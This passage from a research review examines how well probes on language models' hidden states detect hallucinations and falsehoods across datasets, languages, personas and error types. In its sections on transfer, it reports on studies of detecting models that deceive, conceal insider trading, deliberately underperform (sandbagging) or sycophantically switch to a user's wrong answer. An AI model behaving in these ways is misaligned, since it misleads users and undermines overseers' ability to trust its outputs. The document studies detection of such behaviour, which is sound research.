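Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a similar conclusion from seven datasets, again using models' own answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well to each other, had a similarity above 0.7. The title's "orthogonal" overstates the result. Unrelated directions in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of around 0.02, so even 0.3 or 0.4 would be a substantial overlap.

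In a more convincing experiment, they took the probes from six datasets and used labelled answers from the seventh to find the best weighted combination. This combination still did worse than a probe trained directly on the seventh dataset, so at least part of the useful direction lay outside the other six. The nearly perpendicular directions that Armstrong and colleagues report in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), Lee and colleagues' pilot, and Dubanowska and colleagues' near-random transfer also suggest that the useful direction differs between datasets.

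A probe can also do worse on new statements about the same topic. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, every factual statement concerns which country a city is in. Some require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities was almost perfect on such lists but had an AUROC of about 0.6 on lists of five. Training a new probe on the longer lists raised this only to 0.75. Most of the loss remained, perhaps because the model hasn't computed the count by the end of the sentence.

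Transfer also depends on the wording of the prompt. When the same study put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new truth directions had little similarity to the old ones. Probes trained on arithmetic then transferred almost perfectly to simple facts, which they had not done without the question. Conversation length also affects transfer. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found good transfer between short conversations that end in a lie, but poor transfer to longer ones.

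### How both sides could be right

A general direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer, because training on one kind of material doesn't favor that direction over narrower ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying and colleagues, proposes that general directions, narrow directions and everything in between coexist. Under this hypothesis, a probe learns a mixture of whichever directions help on its training data.

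Suppose, for example, that the mean hidden states of true and false answers to each kind of question differ by 1 unit along a shared direction and by 2 units along a direction specific to that kind. All these directions are perpendicular, and true answers and false answers each have a standard deviation of 1 along every one. The mean-difference directions of any two kinds then have a cosine similarity of only 0.2, although the shared direction alone would give an AUROC of 0.76 on every kind.

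Now compute one mean-difference direction from $n$ kinds of question in equal numbers. The shared part is present in all of them and adds up, while each specific part comes from only one kind. On a new kind of question,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n}{2(n+4)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Kinds of question in training | AUROC on a kind used in training | AUROC on a new kind |
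|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 40 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Training the detector on more varied questions raises its score on new questions but lowers it on familiar ones. The added variety can't raise the score on new questions above 0.76, the score that the shared direction provides.

Ying and colleagues tested their idea on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They supplied the test statements to the model. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and transferred well to the other four, and to some existing tests in which the model deceives someone in its own words.

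Two further datasets defeated these probes, with AUROCs of about 0.55:

- In the sycophancy set, the model answers a science question, then gets it again from a user who claims expertise and states a different answer. It counts as lying if the model switches to the user's answer.
- In the "expectation-inverted" set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counts as the lie, because the user expected a false one.

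The second failure is weak evidence about truth directions, because the dataset's labels are the reverse of the facts and a probe that measured literal truth perfectly would score 0 on it. Sycophancy is more relevant to hallucination, since a model can give up a correct answer to please a user. Probes trained on four of the other kinds of truth detected sycophancy better in a base 70B model (0.74) than in the chat version (0.62), so the training that turns a model into an assistant may have made its representation of sycophancy less like that of other kinds of falsehood.

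A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, roughly matching the best probe for each. Ying and colleagues take this as confirmation that general directions exist, but the joint probe was tested only on kinds of material it had trained on, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. A linear probe can do well on several datasets by adding up a separate direction for each, even if those directions have nothing in common. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that their general direction may be such a sum, which could explain why adding it to the hidden states failed to make the model more truthful.

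Their best evidence that the hidden states contain both general and more specific directions comes from erasing them. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first five directions each worked across all the datasets. Further rounds removed the directions that only some datasets shared. After that, probes trained on a single dataset still did well on that dataset but were close to guessing on the rest.

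Ying and colleagues also offer a better way to compare probes than the ordinary cosine, which gives equal weight to directions in which the hidden states hardly vary. For probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, they use

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test data. This explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If $w_B$ is almost perfect there, a probe that agrees with it must also do well, so the 98% isn't very surprising. Nor can a developer use it to predict transfer to unlabelled material, because training $w_B$ requires labels from that material.

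### Other languages

*MultiHaluDet* tests detection in four languages. Its detector is a large neural network combined with several other classifiers, all of which use summaries of a frozen model's hidden states at many layers. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated HaluEval and TriviaQA items into French, Bangla and Amharic. These are AUROCs on supplied answers:

| Language | HaluEval, Mistral-7B | HaluEval, LLaMA-2-7B | TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | TriviaQA, LLaMA-2-7B |
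|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| French | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.949 |
| Bangla | 0.891 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.863 |
| Amharic | 0.785 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.734 |

Performance drops most in the languages the models handle worst. The best competing method drops even more, from 0.954 in English to 0.623 in Amharic on HaluEval with Mistral-7B.

It is unclear whether this is transfer. The paper says the method needs no fine-tuning for each language, but it doesn't say that the detector was trained on English and then tested on the other languages. It describes pooling the English items with their translations. If cross-validation put the English version of an item in the training data and the Amharic version in the test data, the detector could have learned something about that item.

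The English scores also suggest that the test is easy. The false TriviaQA answers came from a small model, Gemma-2-2B, while the correct ones came from the dataset, so a detector could tell them apart by length or style. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* is a cleaner test of transfer because it trains probes on English or Hindi alone and evaluates them on a mixture of the two.

### Training on a mixture of material

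The most obvious remedy is to train on many kinds of question. Liu and colleagues collected 49 datasets, trained a probe on 41 of them, and tested it on the other eight, which covered three types of task missing from the training data. The probe was about 70% accurate, 14 points better than one trained on a single dataset. The number of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and about ten examples from each dataset, or around 400 labels in total, were enough for good results.

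Azizian and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when they trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh. The probes did far worse than one trained directly on the seventh dataset. At the default threshold, they accepted 52% of correct answers on unfamiliar tasks, but also 34% of wrong ones. A stricter way of setting the threshold reduced these rates to 24% and 9%. A mixture of 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe.

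The two studies may not conflict. Six datasets offer much less variety than 41, and 70% accuracy is still well below what probes achieve on familiar material. Liu and colleagues also supplied the answers, and GPT models wrote many of the false ones. If those false answers share a recognisable style across many of the datasets, a probe trained on the mixture would learn to detect that style. Azizian and colleagues used models' own answers, so their result is probably the better guide for a developer with a handful of datasets.

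### Keeping only the components that transfer

Another approach is to prevent the probe from using features specific to its training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained probes on role-play in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct deceives someone, then tested them on two datasets about concealing insider trading and one about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

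The researchers found the 100 directions in which the role-play hidden states varied most (the principal components) and looked for those that would also work on a new dataset. In one version, they tried the components one at a time and kept those that most improved AUROC on labelled answers from that dataset. The other version needs no data from the new task. A language model read the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and predicted whether the difference between them would apply to other tasks.

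| Probe | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions, trained on role-play | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new task | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained directly on the new task | 0.936 | 0.869 |

(On the other insider-trading set, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little to improve.)

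The search shows that the role-play data contained nearly everything the probe needed, and that the ordinary probe gave weight to the wrong components. But the search isn't much use in practice, because it required enough labels from the new task to train a new probe. Choosing components with a language model is more practical, and it recovered 78% of the possible gain in one case and 25% in the other. Both results concern deception in a single model, and nobody has shown that the method works for hallucinations.

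### Labelling a small sample from the new material

The most dependable remedy is to train the detector on labelled examples from the new material. Ying and colleagues' joint probe could detect sycophancy once its training data included examples of it, and the last row of the table above shows the same benefit for deception. These experiments used fairly large samples, and none measured how few labels would be enough. The closest evidence on hallucinations comes from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who trained a probe from scratch with about 160 labelled answers and got reasonable results on trivia.

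The developer can first use such labels to test the existing detector. With 50 hallucinated and 50 correct answers, the sampling error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.06, so a score of 0.8 clearly shows that the detector still tends to rank hallucinated answers above correct ones, and only the threshold needs checking. A score of 0.2 would mean that the ranking is reversed, as with negated statements, and flipping the probe's sign would fix it. If the score is close to 0.5, the developer should train a new probe on the new labels and collect more labels to test it.

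## What do these detectors read, and which errors do they miss?

A probe is trained to predict labels, so it can use anything in the hidden states that correlates with them. Suppose a model makes up a birthday for an obscure person. The answer is false, the model has learned nothing about that person, and its predictions are spread over many dates. A probe that detects any of these three properties would flag the answer. But if the model assigns high probability to a wrong date that it learned in training, only a probe that detects whether the answer is true would catch the error.

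Probes seem to detect mostly whether the model is recalling something familiar and, more weakly, whether its answer is right. As a result, they catch guesses well but miss many confident mistakes.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A more hopeful view is that a model's hidden states often encode the truth even when its output is wrong. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes can separate true statements from false ones by the early to middle layers, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model lacked the information to tell them apart. If so, a detector could recover information missing from the output.

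Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such knowledge. They define knowing a fact as ranking correct answers above plausible wrong ones. For a question $q$ with correct answers $A$ and wrong answers $W$,

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big]$$

where $S$ is any method of scoring answers with the model. This is an AUROC for a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. A model has "hidden knowledge" if a score computed from its hidden states gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every score computed from its output probabilities.

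The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions that ask for a spouse, manufacturer, record label or author. For each question, each model gave its default answer and then 1,000 randomly sampled ones, and another language model graded them. If the reference answer never came up, the researchers added it to the list of answers.

Three of the scores used only the model's outputs: its probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and its probability of saying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe. The probe's training questions shared no subjects or answers with the test questions, so it couldn't have learned the tested facts from its labels.

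One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Here are Gemma-2-9B's scores:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
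| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

The model would write "BMW" about three times in four, yet the probe ranks both correct answers above the others. But it gives both less than a 50% chance of being right, so a detector with the default cut-off would have rejected every answer in the table. A probe that ranks the answers to one question correctly may therefore still do badly at deciding which of many answers to flag.

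$K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score, averaged over the three models and four kinds of question. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. For Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5% in a smaller test with 200 sampled answers per question.

Some of that gap may come from the probe's training on labelled answers, which the output scores did not use. The probability of "True" was the best output score in every case, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

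Answers that the models never wrote are more striking evidence. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every one of these wrong answers. It can't have done this by favouring answers the model was likely to write, since the model never wrote the reference answer. A probe could sometimes do this by luck, though, when there were only a few different wrong answers.

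Choosing the answer the probe rated highest raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Choosing a correct answer whenever one had been sampled would have raised it to 44.3%. Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but gained only one percentage point.

Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe could succeed in an ordinary detection test by detecting uncertainty, because a model can represent an answer as doubtful without having any information about the right one. Their own test avoids part of this problem by comparing only answers to the same question, so the probe can't do well by recognising hard questions. When Servedio and colleagues held difficulty roughly constant, their probe barely beat guessing, but they used older models. Hidden states seem to contain some information about which answer is right, at least for some facts.

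### Guesses and familiar associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling stored information, whether or not the result is true. They divide errors into two types:

- An **unassociated** error has little to do with what the model has learned about the subject. Asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born, a model might write "Portland".
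- An **associated** error comes from a strong link in the training data. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model might write that Obama was born there.

To sort real errors, they gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. They then blocked attention from the person's name, so that later tokens couldn't draw on it, and measured how far the predictions for the next token moved. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

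$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \tfrac12(P_i+Q_i)$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the predictions before and after blocking. It is 0 if nothing changes. An error counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for correct answers.

Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral's counts were similar. Cheang and colleagues trained each detector on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type, then tested it on 200 of each. The last two methods in this table use a single number and read no hidden states. All scores are AUROCs:

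| What the detector uses | Llama: associated | Llama: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| The person's popularity on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

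(The paper gives two different sets of Mistral figures for the name's hidden states and for popularity. These come from its appendix.)

Every method detects unassociated errors far better than associated ones. Comparing five sampled answers shows the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.62 on associated errors and 0.84 on unassociated errors for both models. In the hidden states at Llama's layer 25, unassociated errors form their own cluster, while associated errors lie among the correct answers.

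Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. Blocking attention changes a model's predictions a lot if it removes a 90% preference for one name, but can hardly change them if the probability was spread over hundreds of names. Sorting by divergence therefore puts most of the confident errors in the associated group, which helps explain why the answer's probability can't separate these from correct answers. The attention result also follows from the sorting, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge. The last-token probe is a fairer test because a hidden state could have contained other information that distinguished the associated errors from correct answers, but it contained only a little.

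A better probe might find somewhat more. This one used the last layer and appears to read the last token of the prompt, before the answer, and neither is usually the best choice. The Volvo question also looks like an associated error, with "B58" leading the model to BMW, but Gekhman and colleagues' probe found the right answer there. A model can apparently give a strongly associated wrong answer while still encoding the correct one, though one example doesn't show how often this happens.

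An overall score can easily hide the weakness. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors. If one probe could achieve 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest, its AUROC on all errors together would be

$$0.16 \times 0.69 + 0.84 \times 0.93 \approx 0.89$$

which looks very good. (In practice, training on both types at once lowered the AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to 0.8.)

The mix of errors depends on the questions. Llama was wrong 95% of the time about the least-viewed people on Wikipedia, and almost all of those errors were unassociated. It was wrong 48% of the time about the most-viewed people, and associated errors were 29% of the total. Users probably ask about famous people more often than obscure ones, so associated errors, which a probe tends to miss, may be more common in actual use than in a benchmark of obscure facts.

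Fine-tuning a model to decline questions had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions that had led to such errors. It declined 28% of questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly, so it wasn't distinguishing between those two groups. Training on associated errors instead only raised the share of associated-error questions it declined from 28% to 33%.

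### Links planted in the training data

Cheang and colleagues had to infer which errors came from associations. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled the associations directly by training models on biographies of 20,000 invented people.

Each person has a name and six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer. The researchers linked surnames to particular attributes with strength $\rho$, the probability that a person gets the value assigned to their surname instead of a random one. Half of the people appear in the training text, each in 50 differently worded biographies. The others are used for questions that the model cannot answer from memory.

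If there are $m$ possible cities, the one assigned to a surname is right with probability

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}$$

Suppose there are 100 cities and no link. A model can then give an unknown person's birth city only a 1% chance, but it may be nearly certain about someone it has read about. A detector can use this difference in confidence. When $\rho = 0.9$, the model can also be about 90% sure of the unknown person's city, so most of the difference disappears.

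Wang and colleagues tested perplexity, two measures of entropy, an attention score and a linear probe. Some of these worked well at $\rho = 0$, but their AUROCs dropped sharply as $\rho$ rose, and most were poor at $\rho = 0.9$. They saw the same pattern when they continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, on the invented biographies.

The model's confidence is reasonable here, because the surname correctly predicts the city for nine people in ten. But if two people unknown to the model share a surname and only one of them fits the pattern, the model has no information that distinguishes them. No detector that relies on the model's knowledge could therefore identify which answer is wrong, however well it was trained.

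Larger models didn't do better when Wang and colleagues trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters to reply "I don't know" about unknown people. Stronger links made models of every size refuse less often and recall people they had read about less well. The experiment is limited evidence about scale because it measured refusal and recall rather than a detector's AUROC, and even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

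In a more informative test, the researchers asked four larger models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B) questions from SimpleQA. To estimate how strongly a question was associated with the model's answer, they took the Wikipedia articles that mention the entities in either the question or the answer and computed the share that mention both. When this share was higher, the models rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, the two models whose internals were available, every detector got worse as the share rose, and most barely beat guessing in the group with the highest share, out of five.

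Appearing in the same articles is only a rough sign that the link between a person and a place is misleading, since people also appear in articles with their real birthplaces. But a detector has to separate right answers from wrong ones within the group, and these detectors mostly couldn't.

Wang and colleagues also prove a result for kernel regression, a much simpler kind of model. In their set-up, a model that generalises well has to use the correlation, which makes it overconfident about some unseen cases. Unseen cases would be trivial to detect in a model that only memorised its training examples, but that model would not be useful for anything else.

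### A scholar from 1500

A probe's reading can also change while the facts stay the same. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models accepted as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The readings of truth probes moved in the same direction, so a detector based on such a probe would be less likely to flag the answers just as they became less accurate.

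Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the hidden states, which reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the answer position had correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The persona must therefore change the answers mostly through something other than these directions, and the probe detects something that changes along with the answers.

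Ghosh is fairly confident that the shift occurs but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Removing a few directions may also leave other truth-related information behind, as it did in Ying and colleagues' erasure experiment.

*When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports a weaker effect. It mainly compares two sets of statements on the same topics. Both sets are false by today's standards, but the historical figure being played would have believed only one of them. Truth probes still classified the believed statements as false overall. The two results may be compatible, because a reading can move well towards "true" and still remain on the "false" side. Readings shifted further in models with emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

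Companies often give their chatbots a persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model represents the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, and that probes therefore work better under some personas than others. A developer should train and test a probe with the system prompt that the product will use.

### Do probes read beliefs?

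The main philosophical objection is that a probe can be accurate without measuring what the model believes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA-30B. After training on other topics, it correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts. On negated facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it to only 53% to 60%.

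CCS did no better. Its probes reached a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate, usually because they had learned which statements contained "not". Subtracting the averages did not prevent this, although it was meant to.

Levinstein and Herrmann think a deeper problem would remain even if probes handled negation correctly. People can label training statements reliably only if the truth is clear and undisputed. Among such statements, the true ones are also the ones that are commonly believed, appear in textbooks and are easy to check online. A probe could get an excellent score by detecting any of these properties instead of truth.

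Nor do the rules of probability single out truth. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$ that it might have,

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{, or not } P) = 1$$

so a probe that reads "true and commonly believed" can satisfy the consistency requirement in CCS just as well as one that reads "true".

They also describe a forecaster who relies on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster predicts the opposite and does well, but the forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs. Similarly, a probe might use a model's hidden states to predict what is true without reading the model's beliefs. This needn't matter to someone who only wants to catch hallucinations, since an uncle who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right. But if the uncle is wrong about mining shares and right about banks, a rule learned on mining shares will fail on banks.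 Probes that fail on new tasks may do so for a similar reason.

In reply, a commenter on *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a discussion of the paper, suggests that the probes should have read middle layers instead of the last, fourth-last and eighth-last of 60. Bürger and colleagues' two directions also explain why the probes failed on negation, and balanced training data largely fixes that failure. The experimental part of the objection is therefore much weaker.

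In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief. It should be accurate, coherent (a statement and its negation shouldn't both be likely), uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its outputs. They treat coherence and uniformity as matters of degree, and say that accuracy and coherence aren't enough by themselves.

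Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested the four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. Large models did well on accuracy and moderately well on coherence. Pushing hidden states along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior, which counts as use. Training the probe on varied data gave directions that were consistent across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts.

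This can be true even though Ghosh found that removing truth directions made little difference. Pushing along a direction can easily change the output even when the output doesn't normally depend much on that direction, which is what removal tests. This is especially likely if the model has other ways of reaching the same answer.

The four criteria also don't solve the textbook problem. A representation of "commonly believed" would be accurate on most test statements, fairly coherent, the same across subjects, and very useful for predicting text. A test could distinguish it from a representation of truth only by using statements on which common belief and truth differ, and those are the cases a hallucination detector most needs to get right.

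*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) raises a further objection, which matters less here. It adapts Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define its own truth. A probe must misjudge a sentence such as "the probe rates this sentence false", whichever rating it gives. No probe can therefore be right about every sentence, but one could still detect false statements about people's birthdays.

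In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing probing methods rest on flawed assumptions, and they propose a probe with more than two verdicts. An extra verdict could help with questions the model has learned nothing about, where neither "true" nor "false" describes its state well.

### Why a learned falsehood may give no warning

Two training sets could be identical except that one always gives A. A. Milne's birth year as 1882, which is correct, and the other always gives it as 1892. Training rewards a model for predicting its text, so each model would be rewarded equally for learning the year in its own set. The two models would store the year in the same way, recall it by the same steps and be equally confident. A probe that reads familiarity or uncertainty would therefore give both answers the same score.

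The false year could still conflict with something else the model has learned. Milne died in January 1956 at the age of 74, which fits a birth in 1882 but not 1892. This conflict would help a probe only if the model compared the dates while answering, which isn't necessary if it can recall the year directly.

In experiments by Anthropic, researchers trained models on artificial documents that asserted false facts, then asked the models to criticise texts containing those facts or to defend the facts against a hostile model. The models mostly stuck to the falsehoods, and longer reasoning didn't change that for Qwen3-32B. Models that had only been given the false fact in a prompt abandoned it much more often. The researchers examined what the models wrote, so the results don't show what a hallucination probe would have read from the hidden states.

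Popular myths are easier to detect. A model trained on the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck has probably also been trained on text calling it a superstition, and a probe trained on labelled myths could pick up traces of that correction. This may be why Park and colleagues' detector, which was trained with labels, did well on TruthfulQA while EigenScore did no better than guessing. High scores on TruthfulQA therefore don't show that a probe can catch a falsehood that the model's training data never corrected.

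Labels can't supply the missing information in general. They can teach a probe that one particular claim is false, but the next falsehood the model has learned may have nothing in common with it except being false. Yax and colleagues' fine-tuned models had a related weakness, since their confidence on unfamiliar questions mostly tracked consistency. If the people or programs that write the labels share the model's mistake, the probe learns to treat it as correct. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against an outside source, which is the most direct way to catch an error that the model has learned as fact.

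The ratings in the table are rough judgements of what to expect from a probe, based on tests with different models and methods.

| Type of error | Example | Will a probe catch it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess about an unfamiliar subject | An invented birthplace for an unknown person | Usually | AUROC 0.87 to 0.93 in Cheang and colleagues' tests of hidden states and attention |
| Wrong answer when the model also has information about the right one | BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 | Sometimes | Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked answers better than the outputs did, but improved accuracy only slightly |
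| Familiar association | Obama was born in Chicago | Often not | AUROC 0.58 to 0.69 in the same tests by Cheang and colleagues |
| Exception to a strong pattern | A birth city guessed from a surname | Rarely | Detectors degraded as Wang and colleagues strengthened the link |
| Popular myth | A broken mirror brings bad luck | Sometimes, with labelled examples | 0.842 for Park and colleagues' detector on TruthfulQA |
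| Falsehood learned as fact | A wrong date repeated throughout the training text | Probably not | Indirect: planted facts survived challenges in tests by Anthropic |
| Mistake in a calculation | A wrong sum | Often, if the probe reads the answer | 0.92 and 0.95 on maths in Orgad and colleagues' tests |
| Detail that the documents don't support | A wrong week in medical advice | Partly | 0.857 within a generator for the Grounding Probe, and 0.64 to 0.69 within one generator and task for Dubanowska and colleagues |
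| Falsehood that suits a user or persona | Giving up a right answer when a user objects | Unreliably | About 0.55 on sycophancy without training examples of it (Ying and colleagues), and Ghosh's shifted readings |
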